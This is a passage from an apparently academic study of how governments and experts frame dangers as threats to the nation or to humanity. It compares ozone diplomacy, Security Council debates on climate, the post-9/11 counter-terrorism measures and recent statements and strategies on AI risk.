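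Formal negotiations on limits began in December 1986 and ended in Montreal nine months later. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed a protocol that froze CFC use at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of those levels from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. The protocol also froze the use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from about 1992. Governments signed before researchers had confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole.

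### What the treaty was worth to one country

Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that the American cabinet disagreed sharply about the treaty. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted deep cuts. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from several other departments questioned the science and the cost. Paul Gigot, a White House aide who shared their doubts, feared that the administration would either penalize its own industry or end up "allied with Germany's Green Party".

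In a May 1987 memo, *Ozone Background Paper*, Thomas Moore of the president's Council of Economic Advisers reported that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. He valued those lives at roughly $1.3 trillion and put the cost of the measures at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. The further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives and also seemed worthwhile, though by a much smaller margin.

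President Reagan met his advisers on 18 June and wrote in his diary that he did not yet have the answers. Six days later he approved every position that the State Department and the EPA supported. Nobody knows exactly what persuaded him. The National Security Archive thinks the economists' figures must have played a major role, while the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, credited Secretary of State George Shultz. Shultz had warned that the country would lose credibility if it reversed its position, and that without a treaty the courts would probably force the EPA to restrict only American companies. Reagan had also had a skin cancer removed in 1985 and another in 1987. None of these possible reasons requires concern for humanity as a whole.

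The EPA published a fuller analysis, its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), after Reagan had made his decision. It is still useful because the agency also estimated what would happen if the United States acted alone. The table shows the net benefit to Americans in billions of 1985 dollars. The top right figure, which is not the EPA's, assumes that the benefits of American and foreign cuts can be added together.

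| | Other countries do nothing | Other countries follow the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| The United States does nothing | 0 | about 2,202 |
| The United States follows the protocol | 1,352 | 3,554 |

American cuts add an estimated $1,352 billion whatever other countries do, though they would probably add less once others had cut, since the first reductions protect the most ozone. Even a tenth of that benefit would be more than six times the $21 billion cost. A country that considers only its own people therefore does better here by holding back, as Nixon's government did with biological weapons, unlike the racing states in the illustrative game. The United States would still gain far more if others joined, so it had a selfish reason to want a treaty.

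These figures depend on some debatable choices. Nearly all the benefit comes from preventing skin cancer deaths, which the EPA valued at $3 million each, and it discounted future benefits by only 2% a year. At a discount rate of 6%, the value of the deaths prevented was still about 12 times the cost. Many of the people saved had not yet been born, so the officials were protecting the nation well into the next century, but they counted only Americans.

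### Why other countries joined

The benefits to the United States don't explain why other countries signed. The European Commission, Japan and the Soviet Union were still resisting large cuts in the summer of 1987, and poorer countries had done little to cause the problem. The negotiators and the chemical industry made signing more attractive to them in several ways.

Substitutes made the cuts affordable. Moore noted that costs could fall well below his estimate if substitutes were cheaper than expected, and by 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, was willing to accept international limits and develop substitutes. Producers could also profit from regulation, because quotas would make the remaining CFCs scarcer and raise their price. The EPA estimated that this would transfer between $1.9 billion and $7.3 billion from consumers to producers by 2000, and it worried that producers would delay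 the substitutes to prolong these gains.

The treaty also made staying out costly. Members would stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, so a government that refused the limits could not expect to sell to those that had accepted them. The protocol would take effect only after eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so the first to ratify would not have to apply the limits alone.

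Poorer countries received extra time and, later, money. Reagan's instructions had already allowed developing countries a grace period in which their use of the chemicals could grow. China and India stayed out in 1987, although they had heard the same warnings as other countries. In 1990 the richer members created the Multilateral Fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

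Members then strengthened the treaty until it required a nearly complete phase-out, and every country has now ratified it. The UN-sponsored scientific assessment of 2022 found that the ozone layer was on course to recover within decades, with the Antarctic hole closing last, in about 2066. The U.S. government estimates that the treaty will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That estimate comes from a model of what would have happened without controls, but scientists have measured the fall in the gases directly.

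National benefit, trade rules and payments largely explain which countries signed, so the humanity frame adds little. The warnings did have an effect earlier. Without them, nobody would have paid economists to value the ozone layer, and voters would have had no reason to care about it. They may also have made governments more willing to act before the science was certain. The private papers do not suggest that anyone won over Hodel's side by warning that humanity was in danger.

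### "Second only to a global nuclear war"

In June 1988 a conference of scientists and officials in Toronto compared the effects of climate change to those of nuclear war. American scientists had estimated in 1979 that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, and that estimate had hardly changed by 1988. In *Second Only to Nuclear War* (2017), the political scientist Bentley Allan argues that scientists moved climate change up the agenda by changing how they described it. They borrowed language from the debates over nuclear winter and the ozone hole, and stressed that the consequences were uncertain and might be catastrophic.

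The new language was not the only possible cause. The United States had a severe drought that summer, and the Toronto conference also made specific proposals, including a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Allan credits the conference with prompting governments to create a scientific panel and, in 1992, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), under which they still negotiate. But he concludes that the attempt to securitize the climate "failed to mobilize strong international action". Global emissions were much higher in 2005 than in 1988.

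### Climate in the Security Council

Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council for the first time in April 2007. Papua New Guinea's ambassador, speaking for Pacific island states, told the Council that climate change was as serious a danger to them as guns and bombs were to other countries. The Council later passed resolutions that mentioned the effects of warming in particular places, including Iraq and several African countries, according to PBS's *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security*.

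In 2021 Niger and Ireland proposed the first resolution on the subject as a whole. They wanted the UN to consider climate risks throughout its work on preventing conflict, and the Secretary-General to report on those risks within two years. The text did not require any country to cut emissions. The International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, called it relatively modest, and the SIPRI peace research institute in Stockholm described the resolution's main purpose as symbolic.

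The Council voted on 13 December. Twelve members supported the draft, Russia and India opposed it, and China abstained. Russia's vote was a veto, so the draft failed even though 113 of the UN's 193 members had co-sponsored it. At the only round of negotiations in October, China had already expressed "strong reservations" and Russia had refused to discuss the text any further, according to Security Council Report (2021), a publication that follows the Council's work.

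Russia, India and China all argued that climate change belonged in the UNFCCC, where every country takes part and decisions need consensus. Russia's ambassador said that the draft resolution would distract attention from the real causes of conflict, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk into Conflict-Prevention*. China's ambassador accepted that climate could affect peace but warned against the "securitization" of the issue, using the Copenhagen School's term. He thought food shortages and the unfair distribution of resources were likelier causes of conflict.

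The second objection concerned fairness. India's ambassador complained that developed countries had fallen well short of their promises of climate finance, and asked them for $1 trillion. China's representative said the draft could give those countries new excuses to avoid their historical responsibilities. Kenya, which voted for the draft but declined to co-sponsor it, shared some of this irritation. Its ambassador pointed out that some of the draft's keenest backers had disappointed African countries at the climate summit in Glasgow a month earlier.

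In *Action on Draft resolution on Security in the Context of Climate Change* (2021), India also warned that if the Council took over, a few states would have "a free-hand in deciding on all climate-related issues". Council decisions can bind all UN members, and India has no veto. Its concern is very close to Hobson and Corry's suspicion that an appeal to humanity's security may give more power to states that are already powerful. The concern was reasonable in principle, although requesting a report would not have come close to giving the Council that much control.

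Russia is a major exporter of oil and gas, so its objection also suited its interests. But days before the vote, it had accepted a decision on climate cooperation in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. In a 2021 commentary on the veto, NUPI, a Norwegian research institute, took this as evidence that Russia will discuss climate security elsewhere. India said it supported an alternative draft limited to the Sahel. So the choice of the Council did matter to both countries. However, none of these texts would have stopped Russia selling oil, so the vote is better evidence of distrust of the Council than of anyone's willingness to cut emissions.

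Small island states had the strongest case for calling climate change a threat to their survival. Estonia's ambassador reminded the Council that climate change threatened the existence of some countries, and Britain's pointed to islands facing rising seas. The governments of such islands don't have to choose between the national and humanity narratives, because both support demanding that other countries burn less fuel. The national narrative doesn't lead large emitters to demand such cuts, because they expect to survive.

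### Did security language change climate policy?

Security language has probably drawn more attention to climate change. Allan's evidence from 1988 supports this, and *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, a review in E-International Relations, credits such language with keeping climate change on the political agenda. There is much less evidence that it has made climate policy more ambitious. Research in this field mostly analyses speeches and policy documents, which can show how governments describe the problem but not what they would have emitted if they had described it differently.

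Governments have tended to fit climate security into their existing priorities. A 2025 comparison, *“Climate security” as a new paradigm of global governance*, found that the United States approached it through military power and technological competition, China through the security of its energy supply, and the European Union partly as a matter of identity. Rangelov and Theros, writing for the London School of Economics, argue that people usually securitize the climate to bring about rapid change, but that doing so tends to legitimize militarized and authoritarian responses.

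Security language may also influence which climate policies a government prefers. *From Threat to Action* (2024) describes a shift since the 2015 Paris Agreement from cutting emissions to adapting to the damage, and links this shift to national security. The link makes sense, because a sea wall protects the country that builds it, while closing a power station helps every country a little. A defence ministry that takes climate change seriously can respond to the danger by raising its runways and preparing for more migrants, neither of which requires cutting emissions or cooperating with rivals.

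Opponents of climate policy can use the same language. McLaren and Corry describe a reversed form of climate security that treats the response to climate change as the existential threat, because it endangers ways of life that depend on fossil fuels. They argue that this favours palliative measures, which leave those ways of life alone. A politician who defends "our way of life" against fuel taxes also has the advantage of speaking for a limited collectivity with visible opponents.

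In 2021, the Council's supporters asked for better analysis, regular reports and more attention to floods and droughts in peacekeeping, which was closer to risk management than to emergency defence. *The climatization of global politics* (Aykut and Maertens, 2021) describes a wider trend of climate change spreading into other areas of policy, and these requests fit it. Such work may well save lives in the Sahel, but it is a modest result given that earlier rhetoric compared the danger to nuclear war.

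### States that expect to last forever

Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer a more fundamental explanation for these disappointing results. They argue that sovereign states depend on the idea that history goes on indefinitely. This idea conflicts with warnings that humanity may end, and policymakers usually resolve the conflict by reinterpreting the danger as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov call this "eternalization", and in their 2024 article they find it in the talks on atomic energy in the 1940s and in the climate diplomacy of 1987 to 1992.

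Their earlier article on nuclear weapons, *Is Nuclear Anarchy Sustainable?* (2023), explains the reasoning more fully. Medieval Christians expected the end of the world, and rulers could use that shared fate to justify a single empire. The modern state emerged when that expectation faded. Without a common destiny, each state has good reason to look after itself, and everyone can take the world's survival for granted. People who take the end of humanity seriously therefore tend to demand limits on sovereignty, as Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell did in their 1955 manifesto. States resist, either by denying that the danger is so great or by trusting in a technical solution. The article gives Reagan's missile defence programme as an example of the second response.

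The UNFCCC fits this account rather well. Its stated objective is to stabilize greenhouse gases in a way that allows economic development "to proceed in a sustainable manner". This describes a long future that needs careful management, with no suggestion that humanity's time might be short. Faith in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air could likewise be a climate version of missile defence.

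The historical evidence is too weak to support the argument. Uchaev and Kvartalnov acknowledge in a footnote that their examples come from Jewish, Christian and Islamic societies, and that China, ancient Egypt and pre-Christian Rome built empires without expecting the world to end. So a belief in endless time does not by itself lead to a system of separate states. Governments also have simpler reasons to play down a danger, such as the cost of dealing with it, and would write much the same documents if they were acting on those reasons.

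Ozone is the harder case for Uchaev and Kvartalnov to explain. By the late 1980s many people regarded the loss of the ozone layer as a threat to life on Earth, and states dealt with it within the same system, without giving up much sovereignty. Uchaev and Kvartalnov could reply that ozone never required a change in the system, because a treaty and some new chemicals were enough. That seems right, but then the availability of a remedy explains the difference between the two cases much better than the idea of time does.

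### Why ozone was easier

Governments acted on ozone loss even though the harm arrived slowly, which is the reason people often give for the failure on climate. EPA officials noted that the costs of regulation would come immediately, while the benefits would accrue over hundreds of years. But the remedy was quick. Manufacturers could replace most CFCs within about a decade, and the owner of a new refrigerator had no reason to care which gas was inside it.

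Limiting climate change also requires far more people to change what they do. A small group of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, but almost everyone burns fossil fuels or uses electricity from them, and some countries depend on exporting them. The sums involved are larger too. India's request was for $1 trillion, while the Multilateral Fund has cost its donors only several billion dollars over more than thirty years. Protecting the ozone layer came with a single clear instruction, to stop making certain chemicals, whereas climate negotiators have to divide up a gradual reduction without agreement on where disaster begins. Laboratory games on climate thresholds reproduce this difficulty.

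Cost probably mattered most. By the EPA's figures, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if it had acted alone and the cuts had cost 65 times as much. No large emitter has stood to gain as much, relative to cost, from giving up fossil fuels. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. Cheap solar panels and batteries have since brought the economics of replacing fossil fuels somewhat closer to those of replacing CFCs in 1987.

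The Montreal Protocol itself provides a good test, because its members later used it to limit climate change. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, in Kigali, the members agreed to phase them down too. The danger and the supposed victim were the same as in the Security Council, but again a few companies made the gases, substitutes existed or were on the way, and the treaty already had trade rules and a fund. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a brief from an environmental policy institute, presents the treaty as a climate success. HFCs cause only a small part of global warming, which made them easier to give up than coal. Still, Russia, China and India had all joined the Kigali agreement by the end of September 2021, less than three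 months before they declined to support the draft in the Security Council.

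## The war on terror: wide cooperation and its costs

On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States killed nearly 3,000 people, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which imposed sweeping duties on every country. The meeting lasted three minutes. Twenty years later, the Council failed to agree on a report about climate risks.

President George W. Bush had presented the danger as reaching far beyond his country. "This is civilization's fight," he told Congress on 20 September, and he asked every nation to join. The referent object, civilization, included nearly all of humanity but left out the terrorists and any government that sided with them.

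### What the Council required

The Council first responded the day after the attacks, when it adopted resolution 1368. The meeting lasted 42 minutes, and all five permanent members spoke (United Nations, 2001). In the resolution, the Council called the attacks, "like any act of international terrorism", a threat to international peace and security, and recognized the right of self-defence. The United States relied on that right when it began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October.

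Resolution 1373 went much further. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind all members. The full text, in the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), requires every state to make it a crime to raise money for terrorism, freeze the assets of terrorists and their helpers without delay, refuse them safe haven, control its borders and assist other states' criminal investigations. The Council only asks states, among other things, to exchange operational information faster and ratify the existing treaties on terrorism.

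States usually take on duties like these by joining a treaty. A treaty on terrorist financing had been open for signature since January 2000, but only four states had ratified it when the attacks came. The Council imposed several of the treaty's main provisions on all states. The treaty then quickly gained the 22 ratifications it needed and took effect in April 2002.

The Council also created a committee of all its members to monitor progress, and asked every government to report within 90 days. Many were late, but all 191 UN members had reported by the middle of 2003. Governments froze a little over $100 million in the first year. This was a meaningful sum, since the attacks had cost al-Qaeda perhaps half a million dollars, but nobody can say how many plots the freezes stopped.

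Russia and China backed their votes with practical help. Russia shared intelligence on Afghanistan, opened its airspace to relief flights and accepted American bases in Central Asia, a region it normally guarded closely. China also shared intelligence, and in 2002 it let the FBI open an office in Beijing.

### Why governments agreed so quickly

Governments may have cooperated widely against terrorism simply because most of them feared armed groups that threatened their own countries. If so, the cooperation is weaker evidence than it looks that a wider referent object brings wider cooperation. When the UN Security Council marked the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks in September 2026, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said that terrorism had struck every country on the Council, "and maybe this explains why" its members still condemn it together, according to Siasat's *United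 Nations calls for adopting AI to counter terrorists* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres called the attacks "an assault on humanity itself", but Waltz's explanation requires only that each of the fifteen governments worry about its own citizens.

The duties also required governments to give up little that they valued. No great power was asked to give up a weapon, as in the talks of 1946, or an industry, as in the climate talks. Most governments had to strengthen their police, border controls and bank supervision, which many wanted to do anyway. The targeted groups had no seat at the UN, so they could not oppose the duties there.

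The Council made agreement easier still by leaving a definition of terrorism out of Resolution 1373, which also doesn't name al-Qaeda. Governments could promise to fight terrorists without agreeing who they were, and each could then decide for itself whom the new duties covered. Agreeing on which groups to name is still difficult. In 2026 the Council prepared its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over references to specific groups, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

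### Why it did not become a new Cold War

By 2006 American officials were calling the campaign a "long war" and comparing it to the Cold War. Buzan (2006), in *Will the 'global war on terrorism' be the new Cold War?*, asked whether it could organize world politics for decades, as the Cold War had, and thought this unlikely but possible. Much would depend on whether terrorists carried out more large attacks and whether the United States stayed committed. Other governments would also have to accept American leadership and the inclusion of local conflicts in the campaign, and the campaign would have to remain a higher priority than any other threat.

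The invasion of Iraq in 2003 badly damaged American leadership. The Bush administration presented it as part of the war on terror, but France, Germany, Russia and China opposed it. The 9/11 Commission later found no evidence that Iraq and al-Qaeda had worked together operationally. This gave governments that had accepted the first American claim a reason to doubt later ones.

Disagreement over who counted as a terrorist damaged cooperation more slowly. UN negotiators have worked on a comprehensive terrorism treaty since 2000, but they have repeatedly disagreed over whether it should cover people fighting a foreign occupation and whether it should cover the armed forces of states. In its 2018 defence strategy, the Pentagon replaced terrorism with competition between states as the main concern of American national security.

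Buzan's doubts look justified, but much of the cooperation survived. In 2025, officials working for the Council's committee visited seven countries, including Norway, Chad and Somalia, to assess their counter-terrorism measures, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026). Such routines no longer seem to depend on the alarm that may have been necessary to create them. A bank clerk, for example, can check a customer's name against a sanctions list without believing that civilization is in danger.

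### Local wars under a common name

Russia had been fighting its second war against Chechen separatists since 1999, and Western governments had criticized its treatment of civilians. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Vladimir Putin presented Chechnya as part of the same struggle against terrorism. The German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, said on 25 September that world opinion needed a more differentiated view of the conflict. The UN Commission on Human Rights had passed resolutions criticizing Russia over Chechnya in 2000 and 2001, but it rejected a similar one by a single vote in April 2002. The commission's membership had also changed, so the shift in attitudes after the attacks may not have been the only cause.

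China made the same connection in Xinjiang, home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. In January 2002 the Chinese government published a document linking Uyghur militants to Osama bin Laden. The United States listed a small Uyghur group as a terrorist organization that August, and the UN did so in September. In 2020 American officials took the group off one of their lists, saying they had seen no credible evidence for more than a decade that it existed. By then China had detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's counter-terrorism policies in Xinjiang had involved serious abuses, which might amount to crimes against humanity.

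Chechen and Uyghur militants killed civilians, which helps explain why the terrorist label was persuasive. Russia and China would probably have used force without a global campaign to join, and China's mass detentions began long after 2001. Joining the campaign mainly made foreign criticism easier to answer. *Disappearing or Being Disappeared?* places such cases within an older conflict between peoples who claim self-determination and states that claim their territory. Its example is the Kurds, whose homeland lies across Iraq, Iran, Turkey and Syria. A government is much closer to winning that argument abroad once it persuades others to call its separatists terrorists.

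### Powers that outlasted the emergency

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, use the American response to the September 11 attacks as a warning about what governments might do in the name of human survival. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks. It expanded surveillance and allowed officials to detain some migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. Cremer and Kemp call this a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a crisis to reassert and conceal their authority.

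They also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. This is only a correlation, and leaders may use extra powers when a disaster is going badly in ways that measures of severity miss.

The American record is stronger evidence. Bush declared a national emergency on 14 September 2001, and he and his successors renewed it every year for more than two decades. Congress authorized force against those responsible for the attacks and anyone who harboured them. Later presidents used that authority against al-Shabaab in Somalia, which formed about five years after the attacks. Congress had set sixteen sections of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent.

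Some of these powers achieved little. The National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk until Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. In 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. Scholars still disagree about the wider legacy of the war on terror, as the introduction *What the War on Terror leaves behind* acknowledges.

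### Who speaks for humanity?

Bush did not need anyone's permission to speak for civilization, and Hobson and Corry see the same problem in Sears's proposal to make humanity's survival the aim of security policy. Whoever declares an emergency on behalf of humanity also gets to choose which dangers count and which measures they require. Hobson and Corry fear that this could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They note that people have often excluded those they called savages from "humanity", and that liberal states have justified wars as protecting human life.

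A government can hope to defeat a specific threat, but there is always another risk to control. Hobson and Corry argue that if officials use emergency powers to control risks, security measures could spread into almost every part of life. This concern complicates the case for risk-based securitization as the calmer alternative to emergency defence.

They, like Cremer and Kemp, point to a 2019 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on his "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom asked what would happen if science made it easy for small groups to devastate civilization. One of his solutions was for everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones, watched by officials who could send in the police. He also argued that other states might have to treat a country's decision to develop such a technology as an act of aggression. Bostrom was describing what safety might require in an extreme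 case, and he recognized that governments could abuse such surveillance. But the article included recommendations for policymakers, and a government with other motives could use his argument without its conditions.

Cremer and Kemp also object to Bostrom's definition of *existential risk*, which covers both extinction and the loss of intelligent life's "potential for desirable future development". Somebody has to decide what is desirable, and Bostrom thought desirable development required extremely advanced technology. By his definition, a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would accept this. They add that most researchers in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, with a great deal of money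 from billionaires.

This criticism has less force against a narrow warning about extinction. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people want to avoid extinction, whatever future they hope for, and they recommend studying extinction separately from the question of what makes a future good. But people who agree that extinction is bad still have to decide how much freedom or prosperity to give up to make it less likely, and whoever speaks for humanity would have a large say in that decision.

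Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies and other democratic bodies to make such choices, and they expect ordinary people to reject extreme measures. The Patriot Act is a difficult case for this view, because elected representatives passed it by 357 votes to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. Cremer and Kemp could fairly reply that Congress spent only a few frightened weeks on it and did not really deliberate, but leaders who declare an emergency usually say that there is no time to deliberate.

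### Ordinary law and the cost of silence

People who defend warning of threats to humanity can accept much of this criticism and still argue that governments can manage a shared threat through ordinary law. In October 2001 the UN put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets without giving him a hearing. The European Union's highest court struck down the EU's measure against him in 2008 because he had no real chance to defend himself. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such listings, and in 2012 the Council removed Kadi's name.

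The wider rules also changed after Resolution 1373, which mentions human rights only in a clause about refugees. In 2006 all UN members adopted a counter-terrorism strategy that makes human rights and the rule of law one of its four pillars, and the General Assembly reviews it regularly, according to the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *United Nations Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*. In its 2026 statement, the Council also said that force, policing and intelligence alone will not defeat terrorism, the Greek outlet Newsbeast reports in *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

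These examples show that review is possible but was slow. Kadi waited eleven years to get off the list. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, after a leak revealed the programme to the public. China accepted the 2006 strategy along with everyone else and later built the camps in Xinjiang. Limits work best where courts are independent and people can find out what their government is doing, and neither condition holds everywhere.

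A separate reply is that refusing to name a threat also harms people. During the genocide in Rwanda in 1994, which killed at least half a million people, American officials avoided the word "genocide" for weeks. A Pentagon discussion paper warned that using it might commit the government to "do something". The officials avoided the word because they thought it would create pressure to act, though the word alone would not have saved anyone. Hansen made a related point in 2000 about people who cannot safely speak of the danger they face, such as women threatened with "honour" killings. If a security problem exists only when somebody who is able to speak out declares it, the danger to these people is overlooked.

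### When the threat is a technology

Some of these costs would be smaller if the threat were a technology. A technology does not belong to an ethnic group whose members the police could round up. Officials can also define many technologies more precisely than terrorism, using a list of pathogens or a quantity of enriched uranium, which leaves governments less room to include their own enemies in the threat. And a technology has no leader who can use the warning to recruit. In a note to *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver observe that Bush used the word "crusade" once in the days after the attacks, and that bin Laden later cited it at least five times.

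As with the stolen pathogen design, though, a warning about a technology can turn into a warning about the people behind it. In Bostrom's argument about aggression, the country that develops the dangerous invention immediately becomes the enemy. Prohibition also has more drawbacks than it did with terrorism. Closing an al-Qaeda training camp stops nothing useful, whereas controls on biology or AI can also delay medicines.

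The larger difference is that in 2001 the states on the Security Council were on the same side against a group that none of them controlled, whereas the most dangerous technologies often belong to powerful states and companies. Cremer and Kemp point out that these are often the same organizations that control the surveillance meant to keep everyone safe.

The Council has already applied the 2001 method to technology. In April 2004 it unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The resolution did not require the five permanent members to give up any warheads. They could probably agree on a similar resolution to keep dangerous AI systems away from terrorists, but that would reveal little about whether the United States and China would accept limits on their own systems.

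## Who AI statements and strategies say is threatened

American and Chinese companies make the AI systems that most alarm people who warn about the technology. Whether either government would accept limits on those companies may depend partly on whether it sees the other country as facing the same danger or causing it.

Sears thought the attempt to present AI as a threat to humanity had failed. He dated the attempt from 2014, when Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He thought the great powers had instead treated AI as a route to national supremacy. But he finished his dissertation shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) recalls that several years ago few people even in Silicon Valley took the security threat seriously.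 Disbelief may therefore have contributed as much as rivalry to the early failure. Since 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies have signed or written warnings, so later texts are a better test of Sears's theory.

### Counting the language of American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied twenty-five texts from government bodies, technical and scientific experts, and the press. They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", then counted how often each code occurred and which ones occurred together. They used "security" most often (1,367 times), followed by "risk" (1,135), and used "adversary" 255 times.

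The clearest contrast is between two official documents. The 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, had about three times as many codings for militarization (10.67% of all codings) as for regulation (3.34%). President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had almost thirteen times as many for regulation (20.32%) as for militarization (1.60%).

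Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to the institutions' mandates. They also consider whether it reflects the president in office, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term. They leave this question open, partly because Trump's 2020 order on the government's own use of AI used language closer to that of risk.

Neither code records who is in danger. Biden's order used the calm language of risk, but it still aimed to protect national security. The two documents therefore differ much more in whether they present AI as a threat or a risk than in whether they seek to protect the nation or humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells find a clearer difference over whom to protect when they compare officials with scientists. Most of the technical experts named humanity as the referent object and wanted an international response. Even some critics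 of talk about extinction wrote of lesser dangers that AI poses to people everywhere.

The percentages need careful interpretation. A 2020 briefing by the Congressional Research Service had by far the highest figure for militarization, 43.7%. The service writes neutral background papers for members of Congress, so the figure probably reflects the briefing's subject, military AI, more than any alarm. Counting codes also cannot distinguish writers who fear for humanity because they think AI is hard to control from those who fear for humanity because they think China is careless. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not report checking whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way. Some of the evidence about American experts also comes from joint statements that Chinese scientists signed.

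### When national measures protect everyone

Sears expected that much would depend on whether the nation or humanity is presented as threatened. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that this matters less than how officials describe the threat and which measures they take against it.

Suppose a government fears terrorists will use AI to develop a biological weapon, and treats this purely as a threat to its own citizens. It might require domestic developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and it might tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would also make people in other countries safer, although the government was not trying to protect them. Other governments may well do the same for their own reasons, since every state wants to keep its monopoly on force.

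Their other example is the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who copies the weights of an advanced model can run it without paying to develop it. The American government could require companies to guard their weights to stop China from copying them. This would be a hostile measure against a rival state, but it would also make the models harder for criminals and terrorists to obtain.

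DNA screening takes nothing away from China, which could adopt the same rules or help enforce them, while guarding model weights is meant to keep China behind. Guarding the weights might slow a race, because a company that trusts its security can test for longer without worrying that it will lose its lead to theft. But it might also prompt the Chinese government to spend more on its own models, and a habit of secrecy would make it harder to let foreign inspectors in later.

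Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recognize that national securitization can also do harm. States may put AI to military use, spend more on the AI race and take fewer precautions. In the worst case, a government that feared a rival's breakthrough might attack the rival's data centres first.

Their argument is convincing for dangers that each government can reduce on its own. Countries don't need to cooperate to reduce those dangers, so it hardly matters whether officials present them as threats to the nation or to humanity. Limiting the most advanced AI systems is different, because a country that slows down alone may fall behind. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that national measures could still be a first step towards agreement, as they were with biological weapons. But American officials gave up those weapons after deciding they had little military use, and few officials in Washington or Beijing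 think that about AI.

### Four texts with different answers

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence clearly refers to human extinction, though it doesn't contain the word "humanity". It also doesn't name anyone responsible for the risk or propose any measures.

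Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the sentence as threat-based macrosecuritization because it refers to extinction and compares the risk to nuclear war. This is debatable, since the signatories used the word "risk" and governments deal with pandemics partly through routine public health work. Under Sears's definition, which requires a proposal for extraordinary action, the statement is not even a complete attempt at securitization. The lack of detail probably helped, because competitors could sign without agreeing on what to do.

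The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of senior scientists from China and Western countries. Their first three statements came from Oxford in 2023 and from Beijing and Venice in 2024. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, list among the signatories Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal. The signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" and wanted developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted governments to define red lines and to be able to shut down every copy of a system that crossed one.

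Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an AI investment firm, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He expected AI to begin automating AI research within a few years and then to improve very fast, which would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States to secure its laboratories, build a government-led project and stay well ahead of China. That lead, he argued, would let the country slow down for safety at the critical moment and later offer other countries a share of the benefits if they accepted controls.

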